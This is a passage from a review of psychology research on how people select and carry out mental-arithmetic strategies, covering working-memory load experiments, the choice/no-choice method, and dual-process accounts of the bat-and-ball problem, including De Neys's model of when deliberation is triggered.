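In these experiments, removing the counting allowed the strategies to overlap, which suggests that people use one strategy at a time mainly because calculation and retrieval compete for memory. If a selector had picked one strategy and turned the other off, removing the counting should have made little difference. The delay in starting to tap needs further explanation.

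### Going back to the slower strategy

Dayna Touron studied the shift in 67 younger adults and 62 older ones, with a task that required visual search instead of calculation. Each trial showed a pair of words, such as "cat – market", and a table of 12 pairs. Participants had to say whether the pair was in the table. They could scan the table or, since the correct pairs never changed, rely on memory. They saw each pair 60 times and reported their strategy after every trial.

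Both age groups began to use memory after about seven trials with a pair. The younger adults generally stopped scanning for that pair about halfway through the experiment, and the older adults much later. By the final block, the younger adults used memory on 97 percent of trials and the older adults on 66 percent. People in both groups typically went back to scanning several times after first using memory, which the version of Rickard's model current at the time did not allow.

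This may partly reflect the task, because scanning a table, like tapping, requires little memory. But in arithmetic, Reder and Ritter's participants also switched back and forth between "retrieve" and "calculate", more than twice per problem on average. A choice model could explain some of these reversals by temporary failures of memory or by random variation in how quickly each strategy gains strength.

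Touron argues that preference also plays a part. People who were less confident in their memory started using it no later than others, but they kept scanning for longer, particularly among the older adults. Scores on tests of vocabulary and mental speed generally did not explain the differences. Touron's earlier work with Christopher Hertzog also found that older adults avoided retrieval even for pairs they had learned well. Scanning was slower but more accurate, so this was not necessarily a mistake.

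The evidence from confidence is limited because Touron asked about it only after the practice was over. People may have reported low confidence because they had failed to remember answers, or because they had noticed themselves scanning. In an earlier experiment with a similar task, Phillip Ackerman and Dan Woltz found in 1994 that a third of participants were still looking up the answers after training, compared with 20 percent of another group whose memory was tested five times during training. They concluded that the tests had made people aware that they could rely on memory. But tests also give people practice at remembering, so they could have strengthened memory as well as changed people's preference for looking up the answers.

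Rickard's model could accommodate a preference if something gave one goal a head start. Rickard considers a version in which people set the goal of calculating before each trial and, after enough practice, set the goal of retrieving instead. This policy would be a choice made before execution, but people would adopt it before seeing the problem, so it could not explain why they retrieve the answer to one problem and calculate the answer to the next.

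### Practice and the four senses of "separate"

Practice on ordinary arithmetic also changes which strategies people select and how efficiently they execute them. Ineke Imbo and André Vandierendonck measured both effects in *Practice effects on strategy selection and strategy efficiency in simple mental arithmetic* (2008). In one experiment, adults solved simple additions or multiplications after zero, three or six practice sessions. In a second, adults solved them before and after three sessions. The researchers identified strategies from participants' reports and measured efficiency by response times. Practice changed how often people retrieved answers from memory or used other procedures. It made only the other procedures more efficient, and only in multiplication.

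Practice on addition problems, then, seems to have changed which strategy people chose but not how well they carried it out. However, people calculate a different set of problems after practice than before. If they begin to retrieve the easier answers first, the problems left to calculate are harder, which can hide a real improvement in speed. An experimenter could rule this out only by making people calculate the same problems before and after practice.

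Alphabet arithmetic provides a better example of an independent effect. Counting seven letters instead of three slowed calculation but did not change when people shifted to retrieval, so the number to be added affected execution and not selection. In Rickard's model, practice is a poor way to separate selection from execution, because strengthening the link between the problem 4 # 17 and its answer, 31, makes retrieval both more likely to be selected and faster.

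Oh cites research on practice to support separating selection from execution in AI systems, and the tapping experiments show that psychologists can measure the two separately. It is less clear from these experiments whether selection finishes before execution starts. In Rickard's model, the competition ends before the person adds 1 to 13, so most of the calculation comes after selection. But the competition takes place during the first retrieval, and if the long pauses are failed attempts to remember, people select calculation only after trying retrieval.

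The strongest candidate for a separate mechanism that chooses a strategy is the pair of goals in Rickard's network, "retrieve" and "subtract", because their units are distinct from those that hold the answers. Each goal gains activation partly from the same readings of the problem that lead to the answers, and the goal whose activation grows faster suppresses the other. The goals do not compare the strategies' speed or accuracy. The model therefore executes one strategy at a time, but no component examines the problem and picks a strategy in advance.

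## Working-memory load: does it change the choice, the execution or both? 1997 to 2008

A second task that uses up working memory creates the same difficulty for researchers as practice does. If people change strategy in response, their average times no longer cover the same problems as before.

A strategy looks more efficient than it is if people use it only for easy problems, or if mainly the most able people use it. In *Analysing Strategy Use in Terms of the Four Parameters of Strategic Competence*, Luwel and Verschaffel (2008) call these distortions selection effects.

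Suppose a girl solves five easy and five hard additions. Retrieving the answer takes her 1 second on an easy problem and 3 seconds on a hard one, while counting takes 2 and 4 seconds, so counting is 1 second slower on every problem. If she can choose, she uses retrieval for the easy problems and counting for the hard ones. Retrieval then averages 1 second and counting 4 seconds, so counting appears to be 3 seconds slower.

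Now she has to listen for tones as well. This adds half a second to every answer she counts out and makes her trust her memory less, so she counts on all ten problems. Her average counting time falls from 4 seconds to 3.5, so counting seems faster even though it takes longer on every problem. The average falls because it now includes the problems she used to answer from memory, which are quicker to count.

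*Older and Younger Adults' Strategy Choices in Multiplication* (Siegler and Lemaire, 1997) introduced the choice/no-choice method, which removes this bias. In the choice condition, people use whichever strategy they like for each problem, which shows what they select. In the no-choice conditions, one for each strategy, they must use that strategy on every problem, which shows how well they execute it. If the girl has to retrieve all ten answers and then count out all ten, she averages 2 seconds for retrieval and 3 seconds for counting, so the true difference is 1 second. With the tones, forced counting takes 3.5 seconds, so the tones slow her counting by 0.5 seconds.

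Siegler and Lemaire had people in their twenties and seventies multiply large numbers in their heads, with a calculator or with pencil and paper. How often people chose a strategy for a problem depended most on its speed and accuracy relative to the other strategies. Features of the problem also had an independent effect. Both age groups performed better when they could choose their strategy.

Comparing the two conditions also shows how well people choose. Luwel and Verschaffel asked people how many coloured blocks there were in a grid. People can add up the blocks, but when there are many it is quicker to count the empty squares and subtract them from the total. Suppose, in a grid of 100 squares, adding takes half a second per block, while subtracting takes 10 seconds plus half a second per empty square. The two methods take equally long at 60 blocks. Someone who switches to subtracting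 only at 75 blocks will spend 35 seconds on a grid with 70 blocks that they could have finished in 25. Free choice alone can't reveal this mistake, because it provides no subtraction times for this person below 75 blocks.

### Slower counting, but no less of it

In 2002 Steven Hecht studied working memory and simple addition using free choice alone. Thirty-four undergraduates judged whether equations such as 4 + 3 = 8 were true, and reported after each one how they had decided. They did this under three conditions: in silence, while repeating a letter about every 0.9 seconds, and while saying the letters A to F in random order at the same pace. Saying random letters was the heaviest load, because the students had to keep deciding what to say next.

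When the equations were true, the load hardly changed the mix of strategies. The students reported retrieval on 70 percent of trials in silence and 69 percent with random letters, and counting on 14 and 12 percent respectively. But the load slowed each step of counting. Response times rose by about 127 milliseconds per count in silence, 233 with a repeated letter and 280 with random letters. Hecht found no such slowing in retrieval, and concluded that working memory contributes to carrying out the counting strategy but not to choosing a strategy.

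The evidence on selection is less clear for false equations, which students could reject because they "just looked wrong", without working out the sum. Load made students use this shortcut somewhat more. They reported using it on 9 percent of trials in silence, 13 percent with a repeated letter and 15 percent with random letters, a statistically reliable increase.

Hecht's response times may also be biased because the students were always free to choose their strategy, as Imbo and Vandierendonck (2007) point out in *The role of phonological and executive working memory resources in simple arithmetic*. Each count took almost twice as long when students repeated a letter, yet the average time for answers reached by counting did not rise (1,827 milliseconds, against 1,852 in silence). One possible reason is that students used counting for different sums when they were repeating a letter.

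Retrieved answers also took about 300 milliseconds longer with random letters. Hecht attributed this to the later steps of comparing the answer with the one on the screen and choosing a button. Imbo and Vandierendonck think recall itself may need some working memory. The students' reports may also have missed a shift between counting and retrieval. Uittenhove and colleagues argue that adults mistake one for the other on very small sums, and Hecht's equations included some of these.

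Counting became slower but no less common, and Hecht took this as evidence against the idea that adults keep counting because it is efficient for them. As an objection to Siegler and Shipley's program, this is weaker than it may seem, because a slow strategy in the program loses strength only as its track record changes, and 72 equations would hardly alter a record that a person has built up since childhood.

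### Rounding down or rounding up

Adults retrieve the answers to most simple sums from memory, so a working-memory load can do little to change which strategy they choose. In *Working Memory, Strategy Execution, and Strategy Selection in Mental Arithmetic* (2007), Imbo, Duverne and Lemaire instead asked 72 students to estimate products that people don't know by heart, such as 63 × 78. They allowed only two strategies. Rounding both numbers down gives 60 × 70 = 4,200, and rounding both up gives 70 × 80 = 5,600. The exact product is 4,914, so rounding up is slightly better here, with an error of 686 compared with 714 for rounding down.

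Rounding up is the harder strategy because a person has to raise both tens digits, remember digits that are not on the screen and multiply larger numbers. It usually gives the closer estimate when the units digits add up to a large number, as in 68 × 34, and rounding down usually does when they add up to a small one, as in 26 × 71.

One group of students always rounded down, another always rounded up, and a third was told to choose whichever strategy would give the closer estimate on each problem. Everyone estimated the same 80 products twice. In one round they also heard a tone about every two seconds and pressed one key if it was high and another if it was low. Half the students did this round first.

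Siegler and Lemaire's method normally tests the same people with and without a choice. Imbo and colleagues used separate groups so that practice with a required strategy would not influence the free choices. The experiment therefore can't show which strategy would have been faster for each person in the free-choice group. They defined the "best" strategy as the one that gave the closer estimate.

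The main results were as follows. The times for each strategy come from Lemaire's later review.

| Group | Measure | No tones | Tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rounding down | Time (ms) | 2,622 | 3,090 |
| Always rounding up | Time (ms) | 4,596 | 5,734 |
| Both compulsory groups | Average time (ms) | 3,609 | 4,412 |
| Free choice | Rounding down (%) | 53 | 62 |
| Free choice | Best strategy chosen (%) | 62 | 59 |

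The tones clearly impaired execution. They slowed rounding down by 468 milliseconds, or 18 percent, and rounding up, the harder strategy, by 1,138 milliseconds, or 25 percent. In Cragg and colleagues' experiment on simple addition, by contrast, the memory demand had slowed retrieval and counting by the same proportion. The tones also raised the compulsory groups' error rate in carrying out their strategy, from 7.7 to 11.9 percent on the easier products and from 17.0 to 24.1 percent on the harder ones.

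The tones also changed selection. The free group rounded down more often, by 12 percentage points on problems where rounding up was better and by 6 points on problems where rounding down was better. The share of best choices fell because these increases were unequal. Equal increases would have added as many good choices as bad ones, leaving the share at 62 percent.

However, a drop of three points is only about two problems in 80, and it barely reached statistical significance. The students also chose poorly without the tones, since tossing a coin would have picked the best strategy half the time. The published averages imply that they rounded down on about 65 percent of the problems where that was the best strategy and 41 percent of the others, a d′ of roughly 0.6. With the tones, the figures were 71 and 53 percent, a d′ of about 0.5. Schunn and colleagues' participants, who chose between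 retrieval and calculation in well under a second, had averaged a d′ of about 2.

### Did the tones impair the choosing?

Imbo and colleagues conclude that choosing a strategy requires working memory. To find the better strategy, people had to look at the units digits and judge whether their sum was large or small, and the tones may have interfered with that.

But the tones would also affect selection even if they only made rounding up more laborious. Rounding up took about 2 seconds longer than rounding down without the tones, and about 2.6 seconds longer with them. Someone who weighs precision against effort would therefore round down more often with the tones, even if the tones didn't change how they weighed the two. The students were told to choose the more precise estimate, but they may still have considered effort. The two explanations predict much the same choices in this experiment.

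The times in the free group suggest that choosing took considerable effort. Averaged over the two strategies, these students took 6,788 milliseconds without the tones and 8,025 milliseconds with them, about 3.2 and 3.6 seconds longer, respectively, than the compulsory groups. The extra time is only a rough measure of how long they spent choosing, because the groups contained different people and each compulsory group practised only one strategy throughout.

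Switching strategies probably explains little of it. Lemaire describes a later experiment, conducted with Mireille Lecacheur, in which people were told which way to round on each problem. Rounding down took 2,034 milliseconds when they had also rounded down on the previous problem and 2,202 when they had just rounded up. Rounding up took no longer after rounding down than after rounding up. When people could choose, they repeated the previous strategy on 59 percent of problems. None of the models of strategy selection that Lemaire reviews allows for this influence of one problem on the next.

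Students who chose a strategy seem to have spent almost as long selecting it as executing it, and they gained little from choosing. They used the better strategy on 62 percent of the problems and took 6.8 seconds for each, while someone who always rounded down used the better strategy on half the problems and took 2.6 seconds. Whether people perform better with a choice, as Siegler and Lemaire found, evidently depends on the strategies available and how easily people can tell which one to use.

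### Why free choice hid the effect

In the compulsory groups, the tones slowed rounding up significantly more than rounding down. In the free group, this difference was not statistically significant, and the tones did not reliably increase errors. Imbo and colleagues explain that the free group could reduce the load by rounding down more often, especially on the most demanding products, which left fewer difficult cases of rounding up. The average for rounding up then came from easier problems, while the average for rounding down included more hard ones. If the experiment had included only a free group, the load might have seemed to slow both strategies equally.

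This explanation is plausible, but the free group's times support it less than the statistical tests suggest. Rounding up took these students 1,316 milliseconds longer than rounding down without the tones, and 1,815 milliseconds longer with them. The gap therefore grew by 499 milliseconds, compared with 670 in the compulsory groups. Much of the effect remained, but the free group's times varied too much for the tests to confirm it. The errors are better evidence that the students compensated.

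Imbo and colleagues also note that people in the compulsory conditions who have to round up every time may need to keep suppressing the easier strategy, which could itself take up working memory. The gap between the strategies was larger in the compulsory groups than in the free group, with and without the tones. If suppression contributes to this difference, compulsory use removes selection effects but adds a working-memory load that people don't have when they are free to choose.

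### Simple sums with the same method

Imbo and Vandierendonck used the full choice/no-choice method on simple arithmetic. Forty-five students solved additions that cross 10, such as 8 + 5, and another 40 solved the matching subtractions. Both groups first chose freely among retrieval, counting and going through 10 (8 + 2 + 3), and then had to use each strategy in turn on all 32 problems. Each student did all of this both with and without a working-memory load.

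Each group of students had one of four loads: judging tones as high or low, remembering three letters, remembering five letters, or hearing conversations in Swedish, which none of them understood. Listening to Swedish, a very light load, slowed people down only when they had to count backwards. The three letters had no reliable effect. The tones slowed every strategy in both experiments. In the groups with the tones, the times under compulsory use and the shares under free choice were as follows.

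| Problems | Strategy | Time without tones (ms) | Time with tones (ms) | Share without tones (%) | Share with tones (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Retrieval | 809 | 940 | 38 | 39 |
| Addition | Through 10 | 1,183 | 1,479 | 53 | 56 |
| Addition | Counting | 2,707 | 2,976 | 9 | 5 |
| Subtraction | Retrieval | 1,151 | 1,362 | 56 | 53 |
| Subtraction | Through 10 | 1,757 | 2,275 | 39 | 42 |
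| Subtraction | Counting | 4,455 | 5,708 | 5 | 5 |

Under load, execution slowed by 10 to 30 percent, while the mix of strategies hardly changed. This is better evidence than Hecht's that a load can affect execution without affecting selection, because selection effects could not distort the execution times.

Students said they had not managed to use the required strategy on about 12 percent of the compulsory trials. Imbo and Vandierendonck left these trials out, which reintroduces some selection if the failures were mostly on hard problems.

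A more serious limitation is that the groups were small, with only 10 students in each experiment hearing the tones. Under the other loads, the share of additions that students solved by retrieval rose or fell by up to 10 percentage points, and none of these changes was statistically reliable. With this much variation, an experiment could easily miss a shift as large as the 9 points that Imbo and colleagues found in estimation.

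The students also neglected the tones while doing arithmetic. They pressed the right key for fewer than half of them, or 68 percent in the estimation experiment, compared with at least 95 percent when they had nothing else to do. They neglected the tones about as much when they could choose a strategy as when they had to use a given one, so a load heavy enough to slow execution still did not visibly change their choices.

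Imbo and Vandierendonck found a similar result with children. According to Lemaire, fourth graders retrieved the answers to 46 percent of addition problems without the tones and 48 percent with them, while sixth graders retrieved 60 percent either way. Lemaire found this surprising and suggested that the tones might not have been demanding enough.

Working memory may still affect children's choices over a longer period. Imbo and Vandierendonck (2007), in *Effects of problem size, operation, and working-memory span on simple-arithmetic strategies*, reason that a child can link a problem to its answer only by holding both in mind at once. A child with little working memory would then form weaker memories of the sums and have fewer answers to retrieve years later. Lemaire cites work by Barrouillet and Lépine in which children with larger working memories used retrieval more, although the correlations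 were modest (0.21 in third grade and 0.31 in fourth). Half an hour of listening to tones would not undo years of learning, so this result is compatible with finding no immediate effect on choice.

### Older adults

Working memory tends to decline in old age, so comparing age groups provides another test. Duverne and colleagues had younger and older adults decide whether inequalities such as 7 + 6 < 15 were true, with and without a demanding second task. The younger adults used several types of strategy, while the older ones mainly used one. This difference was about the same under load. The older adults were also at a particular disadvantage on the hardest problems, and the load widened this gap.

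The load thus widened the age gap in execution but not in selection. It could still have changed both groups' choices equally. The effect on execution also depended on older adults being slower in general. If they take one and a half times as long over everything, a load that slows a younger adult by 200 milliseconds will slow an older one by 300, even if age has no special effect on how people carry out a strategy.

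Estimation again gave a different result. In *Adults' age-related differences in adaptivity of strategy choices*, younger and older adults preferred the same strategies overall, but the older adults were slower, less accurate and worse at matching the strategy to the problem. In children, too, the quality of these choices seems to depend on mental control. Lemaire reports that third graders picked the better way to round sums such as 36 + 78 on 65 percent of problems, and seventh graders on 80 percent. Scores on tests of mental control accounted for about two thirds of the age-related variation. These findings are correlational, however, and because the study had no compulsory condition, it could not show whether children with better control also executed the strategies better.

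### Two ways of settling on a strategy

The four studies of adults under load give the following picture.

| Study | Task | Load | Effect on selection | Effect on execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hecht | Judging sums such as 4 + 3 = 8 | Random letters | None on true equations; more "looks wrong" answers on false ones | Slower counting steps |
| Imbo and colleagues | Estimating products such as 63 × 78 | Tones | More rounding down; slightly fewer best choices | Both strategies slower, rounding up most |
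| Imbo and Vandierendonck | Simple additions and subtractions | Tones | No reliable change | Every strategy slower |
| Duverne and colleagues | Judging 7 + 6 < 15, younger and older adults | Demanding second task | Age difference unchanged | Larger age difference on the hardest problems |

Load affected execution in every study, but it clearly affected selection only in estimation. Imbo and colleagues suggest that selection may require working memory when no single strategy is as dominant as retrieval is in simple arithmetic. They also note that their students were told to look for the best strategy, while Hecht's were not. Some experiments on reasoning have also found that load makes people turn to less demanding strategies.

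The models in earlier sections suggest a more specific reason. With 8 + 5, the answer either comes to mind or it doesn't, and that may be enough to settle the strategy without a comparison of retrieval and counting, which the tones could disturb. With 63 × 78, no answer comes to mind, and people have to work out the better strategy from the digits. That choice is itself a small calculation, so a load that slows other calculations would probably affect it too. The difference would also explain why people took seconds to choose between rounding up and rounding down, but only about 600 milliseconds to choose between "retrieve" and "calculate". Nobody has tested this explanation directly by applying the same load to both kinds of choice in the same people.

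### What a double dissociation would require

Psychologists call it a single dissociation when a factor changes execution but not selection. Imbo and Vandierendonck's experiments come close to showing one. This is weak evidence that selection and execution are independent, because selection may be harder to shift. Suppose someone always uses the faster strategy, and takes 1 second to retrieve the answer to 6 + 7 and 4 seconds to count it out. If a load raises these times to 1.5 and 5 seconds, this person will still use retrieval. The load doesn't change the choice, even though the choice depends entirely on how fast the person can execute each strategy.

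A double dissociation also needs the opposite result, in which a factor changes selection but not execution. Both results should come from the same task. The researchers would have to measure execution while participants are required to use a given strategy, because a change in selection would otherwise distort the times. They would also need enough participants to show that the missing effects are close to zero, and ten per group is too few.

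None of the load studies meets these conditions. In estimation, the tones impaired both selection and execution, and the simple sums provide only one half of the pattern. Torbeyns, Verschaffel and Ghesquière (2004) found the same half in *Efficiency and Adaptiveness of Multiple School-Taught Strategies*. They asked 83 first graders to solve sums such as 7 + 8 either by going through 10 or by starting from a double (7 + 7 + 1). When pupils were told which strategy to use, the strongest took about 9 seconds and the weakest about 15. Yet the strongest pupils chose the strategy that was faster for them on 58 percent of sums and the weakest on 66 percent, and the difference was not reliable. There were only five sums, however, and timing each strategy once per sum is weak evidence of which was faster for a particular child. The groups also differed in which strategy they chose, with the weakest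 pupils going through 10 on 62 percent of sums and the middle group on 32 percent.

Two other experiments found effects on choice or execution alone. In Schunn and colleagues' experiment, showing people a problem without letting them answer it made them more likely to choose "retrieve" but did not make their answers faster. In Rickard's alphabet arithmetic, having more letters to count slowed calculation but did not change when people switched to recalling the answers. The results complement each other, but they come from different tasks and different people, and neither experiment used compulsory conditions.

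The estimation task could provide a proper test if students announced their choice before multiplying and the tones sounded either only before the announcement or only after it. If early tones worsened choices without slowing multiplication, and late tones slowed multiplication without changing choices, selection and execution would be independent in this task. Students must not be able to predict when the late tones will come, because they might then choose the easier strategy in anticipation. Like Reder and Ritter's task, the test would not show whether people normally choose a strategy before they start to use it.

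Even a double dissociation would not establish that choice and execution are separate mechanisms. The pupil in the opening section who always looks in memory first would produce one without having a separate mechanism for choosing. If the tones impaired both choice and execution, that would not establish a single mechanism either, because two separate processes could both draw on working memory.

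The research on load that Oh cites shows that experimenters can measure selection and execution separately. But they do this by removing people's choice of strategy in some conditions, so the two processes may not be separate in the mind of someone who is free to choose.

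## Fast and slow thinking: who decides when to deliberate? 1996 to the present

Dual-process theory also uses working memory to distinguish two kinds of thinking. Type 1 is fast and intuitive and needs no working memory, while Type 2 is slow and deliberate and depends on it heavily. Most adults use Type 1 to halve $100 and Type 2 to work out 17 percent of $86. On many problems, people can either trust an intuition or think further, and something has to determine which they do.

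Steven Sloman argued in 1996 for two systems of reasoning, one associative and one rule-based. In 2000 Keith Stanovich and Richard West popularised the names System 1 and System 2, which AI engineers have since borrowed for fast and slow models, as in Roitman's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). Stanovich and West expected people with greater cognitive ability to reason better because they can more easily override a misleading intuition. In 2013 Jonathan Evans and Stanovich treated the need for working memory as a defining feature of Type 2 thinking. They did not equate Type 2 thinking with correct thinking, since people can reach wrong answers by deliberating and right ones by guessing.

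Theorists disagree about when deliberation starts. Evans, Stanovich and Daniel Kahneman favoured a serial design, in which intuition answers first and deliberation follows only if needed. This resembles Siegler and Shrager's program, which counts only after a memory search fails. Sloman favoured a parallel design, in which intuition and deliberation start at the same time. This resembles Logan's race between retrieval and calculation, except that the slower process can still overrule the faster one.

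### The bat and the ball

The standard illustration of the serial design is a problem from a short test that Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people immediately think of 10 cents. But if the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1, so

*x* + (*x* + 1) = 1.10

2*x* = 0.10

*x* = 0.05

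The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* describes one explanation for the mistake, which is that people split $1.10 into $1 and 10 cents so naturally that they find it hard to resist answering 10 cents.

In an online sample described in *Upon Repeated Reflection*, 53.2 percent answered 10 cents, 43.5 percent gave the correct answer of 5 cents and 3.3 percent gave another answer. *Slower is not always better* reports that people took longer to give the correct answer than to say "10 cents". The serial design explains both findings if everyone thinks of 10 cents first and some people then correct it.

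However, Bago and De Neys (2017) point out in *Fast logic?* that a slow correct answer does not show that the person thought of the wrong one first. Someone might set up the equation straight away and never consider 10 cents. Frederick did report that people who answered correctly had often considered 10 cents first, judging by what they said and scribbled in the margin, but he did not report how many.

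### What starts deliberation?

If intuition answers first, something else has to start deliberation. Sometimes the trigger is obvious, as when no answer comes to mind or a shop assistant tells a customer that the total is wrong. It is harder to explain what would start deliberation on the bat-and-ball problem, because an answer comes to mind easily and nobody objects to it.

The traditional explanation is that the deliberate system monitors intuition and steps in when the two disagree. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, argues that this leads to a paradox. In the bat-and-ball problem, to notice that the intuitive answer of 10 cents conflicts with the correct answer of 5 cents, a person must already have worked out 5 cents, so deliberation has already started. People also can't decide by deliberating about whether to deliberate, because something would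 have to start that deliberation too.

De Neys finds the usual ways around the problem unsatisfactory. One is that people constantly run a low-effort check. But if such a check can find 5 cents, finding it doesn't require hard thinking, and if it can't, the check has nothing to compare with 10 cents. A third system that compares the other two has the same difficulty, because it needs the deliberate answer before it can detect a conflict. Running both systems from the start removes the need for a switch, but wastes effort whenever intuition would have been right. The fast system would also have to wait for the slow one, or else answer before the two can be compared. The last proposal, that people switch only when someone tells them to or when no intuition comes to mind, is at least coherent, but it doesn't explain why some people answer 5 cents unprompted.

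To explain a similar puzzle about memory, Reder's group proposed that people use a quick feeling of knowing to judge whether a search is worthwhile. That feeling would probably not help with the bat-and-ball problem, because it contains nothing unfamiliar.

### Competing intuitions

De Neys proposes that intuition can produce both answers. Adults have practised arithmetic and simple logic for years, so the right answer may also come to mind without deliberation, if only faintly. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, and the person's uncertainty is

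*U* = 1 − |*I*₁ − *I*₂|

where *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the two strengths. Deliberation starts when *U* rises above a threshold and stops when it falls below it again. The comparison itself is automatic, which avoids the regress.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and "10 cents" has a strength of 0.9. If a person's intuition of "5 cents" has a strength of only 0.3, the uncertainty is 0.4, and the person answers "10 cents", perhaps with a slight doubt. If the intuition of "5 cents" has a strength of 0.7, the uncertainty is 0.8, so the person deliberates. Checking the total then weakens "10 cents". When its strength has fallen to 0.7, the two intuitions are equal and the uncertainty peaks at 1. When it has fallen to 0.2, the uncertainty is down to 0.5, and the person stops deliberating and answers "5 cents".

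The formula also covers problems with one intuition or none. Adults have a single strong intuition for 3 × 10, so their uncertainty is low and they answer immediately. For 220 × 30, most people have no intuition, so *U* is 1 and they work it out, for instance by multiplying 22 by 3 and adding two zeros to get 6,600.

De Neys regards the formula as preliminary. One weakness is that two weak intuitions of 0.1 produce as much uncertainty as two strong ones of 0.9, although a conflict between weak intuitions hardly seems worth deliberating about. De Neys suggests that multiplying *U* by both strengths might fix this, giving 0.01 for the weak pair and 0.81 for the strong pair. But the product is zero whenever either intuition is missing, so people would never deliberate about an entirely new problem.

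The comparison of strengths determines whether a person deliberates, so it is a kind of strategy selection. It overlaps with execution, because it starts only once intuition has begun to produce answers and continues until deliberation ends. It does not determine which deliberate strategy the person uses. Someone who doubts "10 cents" could write an equation or try different prices.

### Asking for two answers

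This theory requires people to have correct intuitions at least sometimes. To test this, researchers ask for two answers to each problem. People first give the answer that immediately comes to mind, then see the problem again and can think for as long as they like. If people reach correct answers by correcting their intuitions, those whose final answer is correct should usually have given a wrong answer first.

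Bago and De Neys used this design in four online experiments with 419 people. Each person solved eight probability problems and eight logic problems. In a typical probability problem, a group contains 995 engineers and 5 boxers, someone picked at random from it is strong, and people had to judge whether that person was more likely to be an engineer or a boxer. The stereotype suggests a boxer, but the group has far more engineers. In the logic problems, people judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises, as in "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Roses are flowers." The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. Half the problems had no such conflict, for example because the group had 995 boxers and 5 engineers.

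The first experiment relied on instructions to answer quickly. In the second, people had three seconds to give their first answer once the question appeared. A separate group had needed almost that long just to read the problems and click on an answer, so there was little time to deliberate. In the third experiment there was no deadline, but people had to remember a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid while giving their first answer. The fourth used both the deadline and the dots. Bago and De Neys discarded trials on which people answered too late or misremembered the dots. These were about 17 percent of the trials in the fourth experiment.

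The table shows the percentage of conflict problems with each pair of answers.

| First and final answer | Probability, all experiments | Probability, deadline and dots | Logic, all experiments | Logic, deadline and dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 30.0 | 32.7 | 42.3 | 49.7 |
| Wrong, then right | 10.1 | 10.7 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 56.7 | 53.4 | 48.1 | 43.1 |
| Right, then wrong | 3.2 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

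When people's final answer was right, their first answer had also been right in 75 percent of cases for probability problems and 88 percent for logic problems. The deadline and the dots did not make this pattern less common. People sometimes corrected a wrong first answer, as the serial design predicts, but they kept it much more often.

With only two answers to choose from, half of all guesses would be right. Bago and De Neys reply that people who were guessing would have done no better on problems without a conflict than on problems with one, yet without a conflict the first answer was right about 92 percent of the time for probability and 77 percent for logic. This rules out guessing on every problem, but some correct answers could still be lucky guesses. If people only ever guessed or followed the misleading cue, and guessed equally often on both kinds of problem, their scores with and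 without a conflict would add up to 100 percent. They add up to about 125 for probability (33 + 92) and 123 for logic (46 + 77). By this rough calculation, people based about a quarter of their first answers on the numbers or the logic. Guesses could account for about half of the correct first answers to logic problems with a conflict, and a smaller share of those to probability problems with a conflict.

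People might also keep a first answer simply because they have committed to it. Such commitment seems to have had little effect, since final answers were about as accurate as those in earlier experiments that asked for only one answer.

In *The Smart System 1* (2019), Bago and De Neys reported seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem and again found that people who ended with the correct answer had often given it at first. But people often struggled to explain a correct first answer until they had deliberated, when their explanations were much better. In *The Smart Intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found that cognitive capacity correlated more strongly with giving a correct first answer (0.44) than with correcting a wrong one (0.22). This goes against the idea that capable people reason well mainly because they override their intuitions.

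Correct intuitions may come from practice, but there is little direct evidence for this. In *Extensive Repeated Practice Cues Intuitive Insight into the Bat-and-Ball Problem* (2019), Raoelison and De Neys gave people 100 versions of the problem. Those who learned to solve it were as likely to do so by immediate insight as by careful deliberation. If correct intuitions always began as deliberate answers that practice made automatic, deliberation should have come first more often.

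Deliberation still helps. In a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020), which De Neys cites, preventing people from deliberating reduced accuracy on a range of reasoning problems from 62 to 52 percent. This drop is much smaller than one would expect if correct answers always required deliberation.

### Disputes about the switch

In one of the 34 replies published alongside De Neys's article, Simon Handley and colleagues argued that people may give the right answer intuitively by using a superficial cue. In the boxer problem, for example, someone who always picks the larger group will be right without considering probability. De Neys expects some overlap between the intuitive and deliberate reasons for an answer, but agrees that experiments have to settle how much.

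Stanovich and Maggie Toplak replied that as early as 2000 they had abandoned the idea that only deliberation can produce the correct answer. De Neys questions the date but accepts that Stanovich and Evans no longer hold that view. The dispute is therefore more about how the switch between intuition and deliberation works than about whether correct intuitions exist.

Jeffrey Sherman and Samuel Klein objected that detecting a conflict seems to require attention and effort, so it is unlikely to be automatic. They also worried that the theory cannot be tested if any check that looks deliberate could be an automatic copy of a deliberate one. De Neys acknowledges a related problem with the experiments. Dual-process theory does not specify how little time or how much cognitive load would rule out deliberation, so a critic can always say that people deliberated a little before their first answer.

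Sherman and Klein doubt that a serial design is more efficient and point to models in which the deliberate process takes priority. In Larry Jacoby's account of recognition memory, people rely on familiarity only when they fail to recollect the event. In Reder's account, familiarity comes first and determines whether people try to recall an answer.

Richard Shiffrin, Walter Schneider and Logan defended the older distinction between knowledge in long-term memory and control processes in short-term memory. They noted that researchers on automatic processing often see the two as running in parallel and interacting. De Neys considers constant parallel processing too wasteful to be plausible, but his argument rests on efficiency rather than on observations of how people think. Bajic and Rickard's tapping experiments suggest an intermediate possibility, that people start one process at a time but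 can sometimes then run both at once.

Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, prefer a different trigger for deliberation. In Valerie Thompson's account, an intuitive answer comes with a feeling of rightness, and people think again when that feeling is weak. De Neys replies that the theory must still explain why the feeling is weak, and that a competing intuition would explain it. But speed may also explain it. In Koriat's experiments, people felt surer of knowing a string of letters when the letters came to mind quickly, so a slow answer could feel doubtful even if no other answer competed with it.

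Miroslav Sirota raises the problem of when to stop deliberating. Someone stuck on a hard mathematical problem has no good intuition and makes no progress, so their uncertainty stays high and, according to the formula, they would keep thinking forever. Sirota suggests that motivation alters the threshold. De Neys agrees that the model needs something like this.

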